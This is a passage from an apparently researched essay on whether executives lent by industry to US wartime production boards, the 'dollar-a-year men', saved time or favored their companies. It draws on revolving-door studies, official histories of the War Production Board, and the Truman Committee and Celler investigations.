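When a supplier's employee joined the public body, the body bought more from that supplier, at the same or higher prices. Barbosa and Straub estimate that such moves raised total spending by 1.3 percent. They call the moves "detrimental" in their abstract, but only neutral or in some cases detrimental in the introduction, where they admit that the estimates are imprecise. The second description is safer. Buying more from an official's former employer at the same price may also reflect a well-founded belief that it delivers on time.

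Officials who later joined a supplier had bought from it at prices 13 percent lower while they were still in government, which Barbosa and Straub explain as an effort to show skill. After 2005, electronic auctions won by the lowest bid made it harder to leak information to a favored bidder, and the savings continued. The effect held only for career civil servants. Prices rose after a political appointee joined a supplier. In these data the possible harm came from people who came into government from industry, whereas the usual revolving-door rules restrict officials who leave for industry.

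Two studies of the US Federal Communications Commission reached contradictory results. Emery and Faccio note that Gormley (1979) found the commission more likely to favor broadcasters when its members had come from the broadcasting industry. Cohen (1986) followed commissioners both as they entered and as they left and found that their industry background did little to explain their votes. With so few commissioners, a handful of votes or a different set of cases could explain the difference.

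Heese (2022) may have studied the closest parallel to the dollar-a-year men. He found signs of leniency toward German companies that had serving regulators on their boards. Like an executive whose firm keeps paying him while he works for the state, these officials had a tie to the company while in office. But they were regulators who also sat on boards, not executives on loan to the state.

*Revolving doors and conflicts of interest in health regulatory agencies in Brazil* (Scheffer, Pastor-Valero and colleagues, 2020) found that almost half of the executives of Brazil's two main health regulators over 20 years had come from the private health sector or later worked in it. Such counts show that officials had opportunities to favor firms, but not how often they did so.

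### From permanent agencies to crash programs

None of these studies tests whether companies with executives on the Second World War boards won more contracts, or whether vaccine makers with ties to a taskforce did. Emery and Faccio's method could be adapted to the wartime case. A researcher would need the dates each executive served and his company's orders before, during and after, plus the same order data for similar companies that had sent nobody. The comparison would still be difficult, because the boards tended to recruit from large producers, which would have received many orders anyway, and spending rose sharply just as many of the executives arrived. For the same reasons, the concentration of wartime contracts in big firms does not prove favoritism.

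A regression on the vaccine taskforces would have too little data. Only a small number of companies had plausible vaccine candidates in 2020, and each signed a few very large contracts on different terms. The patent study could detect a gap of 8.5 points because it covered a million decisions. With a dozen contracts, even a large bias or a large benefit could look like chance. For these programs, the reasons officials recorded at the time are better evidence than any average.

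Several of the effects also depend on time. Patent examiners favored firms that might employ them next, and SEC lawyers may have worked to build a reputation over several years. A secondee already has a job to return to, so the evidence on officials who leave for industry reveals little about his loyalty. There is even less evidence on officials who arrive from industry, and it doesn't cover people whose companies still pay them. Barbosa and Straub's recruits had changed employers, so their results are a better guide to industry alumni than to dollar-a-year men.

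The consequences of a mistake also differ. An unjustified patent is one of hundreds of thousands, and a court may later strike it down. A crash program may place one order for a factory that takes a year to build, or run one test of a model before its release. A bias too small to matter across thousands of purchases could decide the outcome when there is only one. But ministers, auditors and the press watch a vaccine contract far more closely than anyone watches a junior patent examiner, whose supervisor mostly approves decisions with little scrutiny.

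Above all, none of these researchers measured speed. They compared officials with other officials in agencies that would have kept working without them. In a crash program, the alternative to a borrowed expert may be a beginner or an unfilled post. If a program spent $10 billion and industry recruits raised the cost by Barbosa and Straub's 1.3 percent, the extra spending would be $130 million. As a rough estimate, using the earlier illustrative value of $500 million for each month saved, the recruits would offset that spending by saving about eight days.

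The 1.3 percent figure probably understates the overpayment that comes with borrowing staff from industry. It is an average over all purchases, including those by hospitals with no such recruit, and it comes from products with a known market price. A program staffed largely from industry and buying something nobody has sold before could overpay by much more without anyone noticing. Even an overpayment of 10 percent, or $1 billion, would be worthwhile if the recruits saved more than two months, but the statistical studies cannot establish whether they did.

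## Official histories: company executives on the wartime boards

American munitions output rose about twenty-two-fold between 1940 and 1944, and executives from industry helped direct the work from the beginning. If borrowing expertise from industry saves a government time, the benefit should be visible here. The official histories explain well how the effort was organized, and mostly call it a triumph. They are much less helpful on how much of the increase was due to the executives, because public money, military buyers and the passage of time were also factors.

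### From the War Industries Board to the War Production Board

Many of the most able men on the Council of National Defense, the advisory body that preceded the War Industries Board, served only part-time, according to EBSCO. The council set up one munitions board to coordinate Army and Navy purchases and then replaced it with another. By 1918 the War Industries Board was working through commodity sections. Each section covered one trade and was usually run by men from that trade. It bargained with a committee the trade had chosen.

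George Peek, the dollar-a-year man in Cuff's article, was a vice president of the plow maker Deere and became the board's commissioner of finished products. Plows competed with shells for steel, and a man from Deere could sincerely, and perhaps rightly, believe that farmers needed plows to feed an army. In 1919 Peek became president of another plow company and brought in Hugh Johnson, the general who had represented the Army on the board.

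Twenty years later Johnson made the case for executives bluntly. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* quotes newspaper pieces in which Johnson mocked the Army Industrial College, where officers learned to plan industrial mobilization, as "a get-rich-quick course" whose instructors, he said, had mostly never run a peanut stand. He argued that soldiers should command armies and leave industrial mobilization to industrialists. Johnson had been both a soldier and a plow executive, so he knew the subject, though he was hardly neutral.

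President Roosevelt did not want the Army to run the economy either, but he was slow to give businessmen real authority. In May 1940 he revived the Advisory Commission of the old Council of National Defense, and three of its seven members came from business. Businessmen held a much larger share of the posts one level down. Gropman lists nine subdivisions for industrial production and materials, and men from business ran eight of them, including executives of American Telephone and Telegraph, Studebaker and the Corn Products Refining Company. An admiral ran the ninth, shipbuilding.

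The Office of Production Management took over most of this work in January 1941 under William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, and the union leader Sidney Hillman. That August Roosevelt placed a policy board above it and made Donald Nelson, a purchasing executive from Sears, the board's executive director. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) point out in *The Paradox of Planning* that Knudsen sat on the new board and was therefore Nelson's superior, while Nelson gave orders to the office that Knudsen ran. The War Production Board, with Nelson alone in charge, replaced both bodies on 16 January 1942, less than six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

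### How companies went on paying, and how many men they lent

The token dollar did not in itself get around the ban on outside pay that Congress had passed in March 1917, because the company still paid the rest of the executive's income. The usual explanation for the dollar is a different rule, which kept agencies from accepting volunteers who might later claim wages. To get around the ban, the arrangement needed either a statute that exempted it or a reading of the ban under which the company was paying the executive for the post he still formally held, not for his government work.

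Congress eventually put the exemption into law. The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed in the first months of the Korean War, allowed the president to appoint people without compensation and excuse them from the ban. A 1962 revision of the conflict-of-interest laws made the exemption permanent in what is now section 209.

The best official head count dates from late in the war. Krug (1945), the War Production Board's last chairman, reported in *War Production in 1944* that the number of dollar-a-year and without-compensation executives on loan fell during 1944 from 796 to 533. He called this a 36 percent drop, although his figures give 33 percent. The whole staff shrank from 17,904 to 12,963 that year, so the executives made up a little over 4 percent of it at both the start and the end of the year. In 1918 the entire War Industries Board employed around 1,000 people.

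The four percent figure understates their influence, because companies did not lend clerical staff. Charles Wilson of General Electric was executive vice chairman until August 1944. The three operations vice chairmen that year, Lemuel Boulware, Hiland Batcheller and Harold Boeschenstein, had all run manufacturing companies. Men from industry therefore held most of the posts that controlled production. Krug, who had come from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power agency, was one of the exceptions. Two union men were vice chairmen for labor and manpower, and a former congressman looked after small plants.

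The count also comes too late to show how much the board depended on borrowed executives when it mattered most. Krug noted that in 1944 the board filled more executive vacancies by promoting its own people, and that salaried officials held a growing proportion of the posts. The share held by borrowed men was therefore probably higher in 1942, when the board was new and had nobody to promote. The 1944 shift is some evidence against the fear that a state that borrows expertise never develops its own, although the board was by then less than two years from closing.

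### From a bomber to a limit on cars

An industry branch, the unit inside the production agencies that dealt with a single trade, helped turn military demands into instructions for factories. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war administration, describes the process. Officials added up every program's demand for a material, such as aluminum for bombers, and compared the total with the likely supply. The total was always too large, so somebody had to decide which program would get less. The agency then told producers whom to supply and in what quantities, and it could forbid plants from making goods it considered nonessential.

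Aluminum was the first material to be restricted. On 22 March 1941 the Office of Production Management ordered producers to fill defense orders first and set a sequence for the rest. Restrictions on copper, steel, nickel, rubber and silk followed within months, according to Gropman. After each restriction, thousands of manufacturers applied for an exception or higher priority, and officials had to judge whether each firm really needed the material.

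Knowledge of the trade saved time in making those judgments. In May 1941, for example, Roosevelt put Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, in charge of coordinating petroleum, and Ickes took his deputy and several other officers from the oil industry. *Full Tide of War*, another part of the Bureau of the Budget's history, describes how his office acted as the oil branch for the Office of Production Management. Before Pearl Harbor, it had surveyed the country's capacity to produce, refine and move oil. It reviewed firms' requests for scarce materials and recommended orders to restrict their use. If new wells were taking steel that pipelines needed more, the office could recommend, but not order, a stop to the drilling. An oilman could quickly judge whether a well was necessary, without having to ask the company that wanted to drill it, as a newcomer would.

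Executives also knew whom to contact for information. *Policy Documentation in the War Production Board*, an article about the board's archives in The American Archivist, reports that officials deliberately bypassed some peacetime procedures to win industry's support and to get information from companies' confidential files. Surveys would not have produced that information as fast. The procedures existed partly to prevent favoritism, the article adds, so bypassing them for speed also made favoritism more likely.

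The same oil office wanted faster price increases than the government's price controllers would allow. It had a respectable reason, since submarines had forced oil off tankers and onto more expensive railroads. But a staff recruited partly from oil companies would also be the first to see the companies' costs as a national problem.

In the car industry, manufacturers' habits slowed the state down. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, the New Deal economist who ran price control and civilian supply, ordered future cuts in car production because the plants were using steel that the military needed. The Office of Production Management, which Gropman describes as full of industrialists who wanted to keep making civilian goods, claimed that the decision belonged to it and took the dispute to Roosevelt. In August he moved civilian supply from Henderson's office to the Office of Production Management. Six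 months after Henderson's order, manufacturers could still build up to 204,848 cars in a single month. *Victory*, the official bulletin of the Office for Emergency Management, presented this as a way to use up inventories before the plants turned entirely to war work.

The executives were only partly responsible for the delay. The country was still at peace in August 1941, and Roosevelt was not ready to ask voters to give up cars. Companies also remembered being left with idle plants after World War I. Even so, an official with no stake in the car industry saw the need to cut production before the officials who knew the industry best did.

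In 1939 Edward Stettinius of United States Steel headed a board of businessmen that secretly advised Roosevelt on how to mobilize. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, the board reported that America had abundant resources for any conflict and did not need to expand its steel or aluminum capacity. Eighteen months later aluminum became the first metal that the government had to ration. The mistake was easy to make after a decade of depression, with mills half idle, but the forecast would also have suited a steel company afraid of being left with surplus mills.

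### Output, and the plan that got the credit

The board's own index of munitions production, valued at 1943 unit costs, shows how fast output rose. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce it.

| Year | Munitions ($ billion) | Main civilian agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | Advisory Commission |
| 1941 | 8.5 | Office of Production Management |
| 1942 | 31.6 | War Production Board |
| 1943 | 56.4 | War Production Board |
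| 1944 | 61.3 | War Production Board |

Aircraft production grew in the same way. Roosevelt's call in 1940 for 50,000 planes a year seemed unrealistic, but American factories built 96,359 in 1944. By Krug's account, aircraft output in 1944, measured by airframe weight, was ten times that of the eighteen months before Pearl Harbor. Prices are an unreliable measure of the value of wartime goods, and the economist Simon Kuznets thought that munitions plants in early 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable peacetime factories. His corrected figures still show war output rising by 68 percent from 1942 to 1943.

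Historians have usually given the credit to the Controlled Materials Plan. Its author was Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the War Production Board from the Army and Navy's joint munitions board. The earlier system had failed because too many officials used their power to mark any contract as top priority. By late 1941 the highest rating, A-1, was so common that it no longer guaranteed a manufacturer anything, and the government had to split it into ten grades and then add higher ones.

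Eberstadt's plan rationed steel, copper and aluminum by quantity. Seven agencies, including the War Department and the Maritime Commission, told the board how much metal they wanted. The board estimated the supply and gave each agency a monthly allotment. Each agency had to trim its programs to fit, then divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed part of their shares to subcontractors along with their orders. The allotment reached the metal mill as a number that worked like a ration ticket. In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the expected supply, and the board granted about 85 percent of the request.

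Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that the board announced the plan in November 1942, tried it out in April 1943 and made it compulsory only in July 1943, when munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. This timing doesn't show in annual figures, which compare 1942 without the plan to 1943 with it. Copper production peaked in June 1943, before the plan was compulsory, and aluminum production peaked that October. Agencies also passed on less metal than they received, which would be odd if everyone urgently needed it.

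Their statistical tests gave the same result. Output of most kinds of munitions began growing faster in January 1942 and more slowly in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition output began growing faster between those dates, in February 1943, before the plan's trial period. When they controlled for unemployment, reasoning that output is easier to raise while workers are idle, the plan had no statistically significant effect on any category. Shipyard productivity rose after July 1943, and the plan could account for a gain of at most 12 percent, but they attribute most of that to long production runs of the same ships.

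Landon-Lane and Rockoff consider two possible defenses of the plan. The first is that announcing it in November 1942 changed behavior before it took effect. They argue that manufacturers had little reason to trust another plan from an agency with a poor reputation, and that a firm that did expect rationing would have hoarded steel. The second is that the plan prevented a later collapse. This is harder to dismiss, since nobody can observe a collapse that did not happen, but they found no sign that metal was still short enough to cause one.

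None of this is a direct test of the executives, because most of them did other work and the plan took power away from their board by letting the military agencies and their contractors decide who got the metal. The plan's history does contain one strong piece of evidence that expertise was scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the plan were almost entirely about staffing, since few people with experience of controlling materials would move to Washington full-time. The shortage may help to explain why a plan announced in November was not compulsory until the following July. A government that refused to take anyone from industry would presumably have waited longer.

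The output figures for 1942 fit two explanations of the surge in munitions, the executives' work and the country's entry into the war, and cannot show whether the executives brought the program forward. The War Production Board opened in January 1942, but many of its people had been in Washington for a year or more. The country had just entered the war, which brought new spending and legal powers. New factories also take time to build, so some of the weapons that appeared in 1942 must have come from plants that the executives had helped to start in 1940 and 1941. Munitions output averaged about $2.6 billion a month in 1942, so if the executives brought the program forward by even a few weeks, the gain was large.

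The First World War offers a rough comparison, because the government also put company executives on its wartime boards then. *Policy Documentation in the War Production Board* calls American munitions production in that war "relatively unimportant". American troops depended almost entirely on French and British factories for artillery. *Industrial Mobilization*, a military history, describes the American effort as so inept that Congress later passed a law to prevent a repetition. The war ended nineteen months after the United States entered it, before many new plants could deliver. Executives could not shorten that delay enough in 1918, but they had four years in the next war.

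### Military buyers, public factories and newcomers

The historian Mark Wilson argues in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that the story of private enterprise winning the war leaves out much of what the state itself did. Military procurement officers placed and policed the contracts, and the government paid for and owned a great many of the factories. Business leaders worked during the war to make sure that the public credited private enterprise for the result.

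The official records, including the War Production Board's own, support much of this. According to *Full Tide of War*, the board left all procurement to the Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and other purchasing agencies. By Gropman's figures, about 25,000 officers worked in Army procurement during the war, or roughly thirty for every executive on loan to the board at the start of 1944. Krug noted that the armed services ran many of the gun and ammunition plants themselves.

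In July 1940 a Senate committee voted 11 to 10 for a tax break that let companies write off the cost of new munitions plants over five years. Henderson and Nelson had devised it, but Knudsen argued for it before the committee, where an executive's reputation with business may have helped. After Pearl Harbor the government paid for most new factories itself.

Procurement officers lacked the training to do without business. At most 2 percent could have attended the Army Industrial College, which had trained only about 1,000 officers by December 1941. Some of the most important civilians on the military side came from Wall Street. James Forrestal resigned as president of the investment bank Dillon, Read in 1940 to work for Roosevelt at $10,000 a year, according to Time's *Draft on Business* (1940). He later became under secretary of the navy, and he and his counterpart at the War Department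 brought in Eberstadt, according to Time's *Out of the Top Drawer*.

Forrestal's move weakens the claim that the government could recruit able businessmen only if their companies kept paying them. But he was not a typical recruit, because he was a banker who could afford to resign and he knew finance rather than the machining of gun barrels. The dollar-a-year system is easier to justify for middle-ranking specialists, who had detailed knowledge of a single product, such as one kind of valve, and needed their salaries to pay their mortgages.

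The government also brought private expertise into public factories by contract. It could pay for an aluminum plant and hire a company to build and run it, which gave it the use of the company's engineers without appointing them to posts in Washington. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the whole mobilization to a gold rush, in which the government offered a good price and companies hurried to earn it. Critics had accused the aluminum company Alcoa of expanding too slowly, but it built plants quickly once government contracts removed most of the risk, and its output tripled between 1941 and 1943. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942.

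Newcomers accounted for much of the rush into war production. Richard Reynolds entered aluminum refining with a government loan, and Henry Kaiser began making ships, magnesium and steel. An adviser from an established producer is unlikely to suggest that the state fund a rival, so these examples matter when the state chooses its advisers. But the gold rush analogy is also incomplete. Prospectors in 1849 already knew what gold was, whereas somebody in Washington had to specify the product, choose among bidders and find the metal for all of them at once. Executives were useful for that work, as were officers and economists.

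### Who wrote the histories, and from what

Participants wrote most of the first histories. *Policy Documentation in the War Production Board* names only three extensive books on American munitions production in the First World War, written by the chairman of the War Industries Board, the assistant secretary of war in charge of munitions, and the director of the Council of National Defense. The chairman, Baruch (1941), reissued the board's report in *American Industry in the War* along with his own program for mobilizing the country in the next war, so the history also served as an argument for his plan.

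Government offices also wrote the main accounts of the Second World War. The board's successor, the Civilian Production Administration, issued *Industrial Mobilization for War* in 1947, according to The Online Books Page. The Bureau of the Budget produced the other official history, although it had drafted many of the orders that created the war agencies. The chapter *Coordinating the War Agencies* describes the bureau's work on them as "most significant", but it is also candid about muddle and rivalry among the agencies. Official historians could criticize poor organization without embarrassing anyone in particular, but they had much less reason to ask whether a named steel executive had favored his own company.

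The records would have made that question hard to answer anyway. The board's offices were at one point spread over seventy-two buildings in Washington, and they did much of their business by telephone. Executives came for a short job and hurried back to their companies, and some officials took their files with them. The staff who wrote the board's history worked largely from a central policy file that archivists had selected for them. It held papers about individual companies mainly when a case had become notorious, and its index usually did not list the letters' authors.

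This kind of selection keeps records of decisions but loses records of contacts between officials and company executives. *Policy Documentation in the War Production Board* gives the example of a note about a lunch between Arthur Davis and William Batt, which a clerk could easily throw away. Davis was chairman of Alcoa, and Batt headed the committee that divided scarce materials among the government's claimants. The lunch may have been proper, but the note would be more useful than the minutes of the next meeting to anyone studying how the companies' interests reached the board.

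The board's special study no. 27, *Dollar-a-year and without compensation personnel policies of War Production Board*, is the document closest to the subject and covers August 1939 to November 1945. As an internal study of personnel policy, it is the natural place to look for how the rules changed and who approved the exceptions. Testing whether the rules worked would also require the companies' own order records, which the Truman Committee, the Senate's wartime inquiry into defense contracts, had the power to demand while the executives were still in office.

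## Congressional investigations of the dollar-a-year men

Members of Congress attacked the use of company men in government in 1917, in 1942 and again in the 1950s. They won tighter rules each time, but the government kept using executives whose companies paid them.

### Sellers on the buying committees, 1917

In the spring of 1917 the government took advice on its purchases from committees drawn from the industries selling to it. Francis Peabody, a Chicago coal operator, led the coal committee, which in June agreed with mine owners on a price of about $3 a ton. Newton Baker, the secretary of war, rejected the agreement as too generous, and in August President Wilson set prices nearer $2. As a coal seller, Peabody stood to gain from a high price, but he may have thought $3 was fair because some mines were charging more on the open market.

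Congress responded in August 1917 with the Lever Act, a law on food and fuel. Section 3 forbade anyone who served the government, including unpaid advisers, to solicit a contract in which he or his company had a financial interest. A committee member who recommended such a contract had to disclose his interest in writing. Officials then dissolved the supplier committees, although men from the same trades later ran the War Industries Board's commodity sections. The act made it risky for a coal operator to steer orders to his own mine, but it did not stop him from bringing an operator's view of the coal market to his government work.

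### The charge of January 1942

Harry Truman, a Democratic senator from Missouri, distrusted large companies. In February 1941 he warned the Senate against awarding defense contracts in a way that made "the big men bigger", according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. On 1 March the Senate voted unanimously to create a special committee chaired by Truman. It had an initial budget of $15,000 to oversee spending that would exceed $13 billion that year, HistoryNet reports. After Pearl Harbor the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, wanted to close the committee, fearing it would meddle in strategy. Truman promised not to interfere with the generals, and Roosevelt let him continue.

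The committee published its first annual report in mid-January 1942, the same week Roosevelt announced that Donald Nelson would take over war production. By then the government had almost a thousand dollar-a-year men and other unpaid appointees, most of them still on company salaries. "In a very real sense the dollar-a-year men can be termed lobbyists", the committee wrote. It did not accuse them or their companies of breaking the law, but it objected that human nature gave them a real opportunity for favoritism.

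*The Truman and Vinson Reports* (Glotzer, 1942), published in a Trotskyist magazine hostile to both business and Congress, quotes the central passage at length. The committee first pointed out that these men had the power to approve every important defense contract. Because they came from the largest companies, it thought they would naturally believe that only large companies could do the work and that an emergency left no time to try small ones. It expected that they would not make a big firm subcontract work it could profitably do itself. They would also hesitate to make producers of scarce materials expand, even at public expense, if the new plants might reduce profits after the war.

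Little of this requires dishonesty. The committee wrote that the dollar-a-year men "subconsciously reflect the opinions and conclusions which they formerly reached as managers". This is close to what Kwak later called cultural capture, and just as hard to prove. The press complained that the senators had named nobody, and without names readers could not check whether a particular official had helped his own firm.

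The committee instead offered evidence about prices and profits. It found that copper, lead and zinc producers had held back extra output until the government agreed to pay more. The resulting contracts raised the price of copper by 42 percent and that of zinc by 33 percent, but only for output above the 1941 level. That limit makes the deal look better than the committee's account suggests. If a copper company used to produce 1,000 tons and the higher price draws out another 100, the premium on the extra copper costs the government the same as buying 42 tons at the old price. A premium on all 1,100 tons would cost the same as buying 462. The companies may well have extracted the premium by waiting, but an honest buyer in a hurry might have offered the same terms.

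The committee also recommended putting the men on government salaries and having them cut their financial ties to their companies. Glotzer pointed out that this did not fit the diagnosis, because a man who had absorbed his company's opinions would keep them whoever paid him. He was right about that, but an official on leave from United States Steel might have something to lose by changing his mind, and the remedy would remove that risk.

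### Nelson's answer, and the bargain

Nelson testified on 28 January, two weeks after his appointment. According to a press caption held by the Truman Library (1942), he told the senators that they were hampering him by frightening off businessmen the war effort badly needed. He said he needed the dollar-a-year men for their essential knowledge of business. He would not ask them to give up their private incomes for government salaries of about $10,000, a position that Glotzer mocked. Time described the open fight as a hopeful sign, because disputes in the earlier defense agencies had mostly been conducted quietly and settled nothing.

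The government could instead leave the experts in their companies and buy their advice by contract, but Truman complained that the Remington company had received $600,000 for such advice. "No one knows what this advice is or what it is worth," he said, as the Levin Center's *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII* recounts. An executive in a Washington office at least had a superior who could see his work and dismiss him.

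Truman told Nelson that the senators still disliked the use of dollar-a-year men but would support him, arguing that one person should run war production in his own way and answer for the results. Nelson accepted limits on whom he appointed and what they could decide. In practice, the senators dropped their demand that the government pay these men but kept the right to oversee them. They had little choice, because if they had denied the new chairman his staff in the second month of the war, they would have shared the blame for any shortage that followed.

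An index to the diaries of Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau on the archive site FRASER (1942) lists a discussion with Truman about dollar-a-year men in early April. That same month, Truman's committee urged the War Production Board to put an executive "drafted from the industry" in charge of planning aircraft output, according to *Discussion of Truman Committee Report*, a point-by-point reply that claimed the board already did such planning. The recommendation was consistent with the January report if the government paid the executive's salary, but it shows that even Truman's committee thought a career official was unsuitable for the job.

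### The wartime safeguards

Nelson's board investigated each candidate's background before appointing him. It barred executives from deciding matters that directly affected their own companies, and it reported its appointments to the committee so that the senators could object.

A background check can identify a swindler or a man with something to hide, but not an honest vice president who will find it unthinkable to close his industry's civilian plants. The rule against officials deciding their own companies' affairs went further, but it left a large gap because much of the board's work consisted of making rules for whole industries. An official from a refrigerator company, for example, could help decide how much steel all refrigerator makers would get. His employer's output would then depend on his advice, even if he never handled a case that named the company.

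The best evidence on the rules comes from a dispute over that kind of decision. In March 1942 Robert Guthrie, a senior official in the board's industry branches, resigned and accused company men of obstructing the conversion of their industries to war work. The committee investigated and, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, concluded in June that the executives could not escape a "subconscious gravitation" toward the industries they came from, and that this loyalty had delayed war production. By then the board had worked under Nelson's rules for several months, though some of the delay must have predated them.

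Reporting may have done more good than the other two. Katherine Scott, a Senate historian, told HistoryNet that "just knowing the committee was watching kept people honest", and BusinessWeek observed at the time that the threat of exposure was often enough to end an abuse. Both statements are plausible, but Scott works for the Senate, and neither statement is based on a count, since abuses that the committee prevented left no record.

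### The carmakers and their plants

The car industry is the case argued most fully on both sides. Critics said from 1940 that car plants could make weapons. That December Walter Reuther, a leader of the autoworkers' union, proposed using their spare capacity to build 500 fighter planes a day. Executives replied that most car machinery was unsuitable for aircraft, and the proposal was not adopted. By January 1942 the government had ordered cuts in car output, but factories were still making cars in large numbers.

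The committee alleged that company men in government believed large firms should not have to convert existing factories if they preferred to keep them on profitable civilian work and have the government pay for additional plants. It also cited the combined profits of Ford, Chrysler and General Motors, which were $430.6 million in the first nine months of 1941, against $408.2 million in 1940 and $296.1 million in 1939. The committee used these figures to rebut manufacturers who claimed that taxes left no real profit in defense work. The figures do not quite rebut that claim because they include the profit on ordinary cars, but they do show how much the companies stood to lose if they stopped making them.

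Clare Hoffman, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was among those who answered for the industry. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1942), he said that the industry would deliver whatever the government asked for if the government placed the orders, supplied the materials and prevented strikes. His argument about strikes was weak. Two of his main examples, stoppages of 44 days at General Motors and 52 days at Chrysler, happened before the rearmament program began. A third, of 76 days at Allis-Chalmers, did delay military work, but that company made machinery, not cars.

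His argument about orders was stronger, since a company can hardly retool a plant before it knows what the plant will make. On 5 January 1942, four weeks after Pearl Harbor, the Office of Production Management was still asking carmakers to take on more war work, beyond the more than $2 billion already scheduled for that year, according to the Office for Emergency Management. The same day, the production office announced a subcommittee of managers and union men to plan the conversion. It disbanded the group after some discussion and on 7 January announced another, chaired by an official.

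If the carmakers were waiting for the government to decide, that is a better defense of the companies than of the practice of borrowing their executives. William Knudsen of General Motors and other industrialists held senior posts in the production office, so the carmakers would have been waiting partly for their former colleagues.

Civilian car production ended in February 1942, after the country had gone to war and Nelson had replaced Knudsen. The committee's June finding supports the charge of delay, and how quickly the plants then changed over suggests that they could have started sooner. This evidence does not establish that anyone delayed to protect his own company. Roosevelt had also moved slowly, for political reasons unrelated to who staffed the production office. Knudsen became a lieutenant general in charge of production for the Army, which Glotzer took as proof that the guilty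 had been promoted.

### How far contracts went to the largest firms

On his first tour of army camps, Truman found that a handful of companies in the East were getting a disproportionate share of the work, according to the U.S. Senate. His committee complained in January 1942 that 19 aircraft manufacturers had most of the orders and loans, while 60 others could not get a substantial contract. Congress responded that June by creating the Smaller War Plants Corporation, the first federal agency to represent small manufacturers.

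That agency later published the best-known figures in a 1946 report to the Senate called *Economic Concentration and World War II*. Between June 1940 and September 1944, the government awarded $175 billion in prime contracts, which it signed directly with suppliers. The hundred largest contractors received 67.2 percent, or about $118 billion, and General Motors alone received about 8 percent. Some of that money reached smaller companies through subcontracts, though much of the subcontracting went to firms that were themselves fairly big.

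The figures fit both the committee's theory that large companies were favoring one another and Scott's explanation that the times favored producers able to meet enormous demands. The services needed thousands of identical bombers, and a workshop with forty employees could not build one. The pattern also persisted for more than two years after Congress had given small plants an agency and Nelson had accepted limits on his executives. If the dollar-a-year men had been the main cause, the pattern should have weakened somewhat.

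The harm to small firms is less clear than Truman supposed. *World War II and the “Crisis” of Small Business* (1994) cites a 1943 government survey in which sales fell slightly at companies with seven employees or fewer, yet 59 percent of them said business was better than before the war. An Army survey in New York City classed only 2.5 percent of small plants as "distressed". The Army had an interest in finding that its purchasing did little harm, and companies that had already closed could not respond to surveys. Even so, small manufacturers could do well without most of the prime contracts because wartime demand extended to nearly everything.

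### WOCs and the Celler hearings

As president, Truman signed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, during the Korean War. The act authorized the government to appoint WOCs (people serving without compensation), the same kind of company men his committee had called lobbyists. Charles Wilson of General Electric, who had served on Nelson's board, returned to Washington to direct the new mobilization. Nobody had trained a staff of salaried specialists in the five years between the wars, so the government again turned to industry for people who knew how to allocate steel.

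The WOCs stayed after the fighting stopped in 1953. That year the Commerce Department set up a Business and Defense Services Administration, with a division for each group of industries. Executives on loan from an industry often ran the division that dealt with it. The department argued that it had to stay ready for another mobilization. This argument was weaker than Nelson's, because a government that needs experts within weeks may have to take them on the companies' terms, but in 1955 there was time to recruit and train people on salaries.

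Emanuel Celler, a Democrat from Brooklyn who had spoken up for small manufacturers at a Senate hearing in 1942, examined the arrangement in 1955 and 1956 as chairman of the House antitrust subcommittee. He was as concerned about competition as about contracts, because a division run by one producer's executive and advised by a committee of other producers let rivals meet regularly with official approval. The subcommittee concluded in 1956 that Commerce Department officials had in many cases simply approved decisions that businessmen had already made outside the government. This charge of capture was more serious than Truman's because it concerned who was running a public agency in peacetime.

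Congress tightened the law in August 1955, while the issue was before Celler's subcommittee. An agency head who wanted to appoint someone without compensation (a WOC) now had to certify in writing that the job required outstanding experience, that the candidate had it, and that the agency could not find a qualified person to work on a full-time salary. The government had to publish the appointee's name and his private employer's, and he had to list his directorships and shareholdings and update the list every six months. On matters of policy he could only advise a salaried official, who would make the decision. The Civil Service Commission had to survey the appointments every three months.

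The requirement to look for a salaried candidate first addressed Truman's complaint, and publishing the employer's name gave outsiders something to check. The limit to advising was the most important change and the one most likely to cause delays. In 1942 an executive with authority could settle an application for copper himself. Under the 1955 rules he would have to persuade a salaried official whenever the case raised a question of policy, and that official might understand copper too poorly to disagree. The official would then have signed a decision that the executive had in effect made, much as Celler's subcommittee had described.

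### How complaints reached the investigators

The Truman Committee was unusually careful for a political body. Over seven years it held 432 public hearings and about 300 closed ones, heard nearly 1,800 witnesses and issued 51 reports, all unanimous, according to the Levin Center. Members of both parties went through each draft point by point before they left the room. Truman estimated that the committee had saved $15 billion across every kind of waste. The clearest saving, about $250 million, came from giving the construction of military housing to the Army's engineers, which had nothing to do with dollar-a-year men.

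The Truman Committee's strongest findings were about things that could be inspected. A citizen's letter alleged that Wright Aeronautical, an engine maker, was falsifying inspection records. An Army official then testified that three engines ready to ship had proved unfit to install in any aircraft when workers took them apart. Truman said that he knew nothing about the steel business but could tell "when the books have been tampered with". Investigators had no comparable way to test for a subconscious leaning toward one's own industry. On aluminum, HistoryNet reports only that the committee thought Alcoa's near-monopoly had aggravated the shortage, while the Levin Center's summary says that Alcoa and Standard Oil had deliberately slowed substitutes or created shortages. The Levin Center's version is a finding about motive, which needs much more proof.

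The committee also found its cases largely through complaints. Truman asked radio listeners to report waste, and thousands wrote in, some of them to denounce business competitors. People had little reason to write in about an executive who divided up the available bronze quickly and fairly. Hearings therefore could not show how common favoritism was. For example, 20 proven cases among 1,000 borrowed executives would mean a rate of 2 percent if investigators had found every case, but 20 percent if they had found one in ten, and the hearings would look much the same. Hearings also could not show how the same offices would have performed with beginners or with the jobs unfilled, which was the comparison Nelson's argument depended on.

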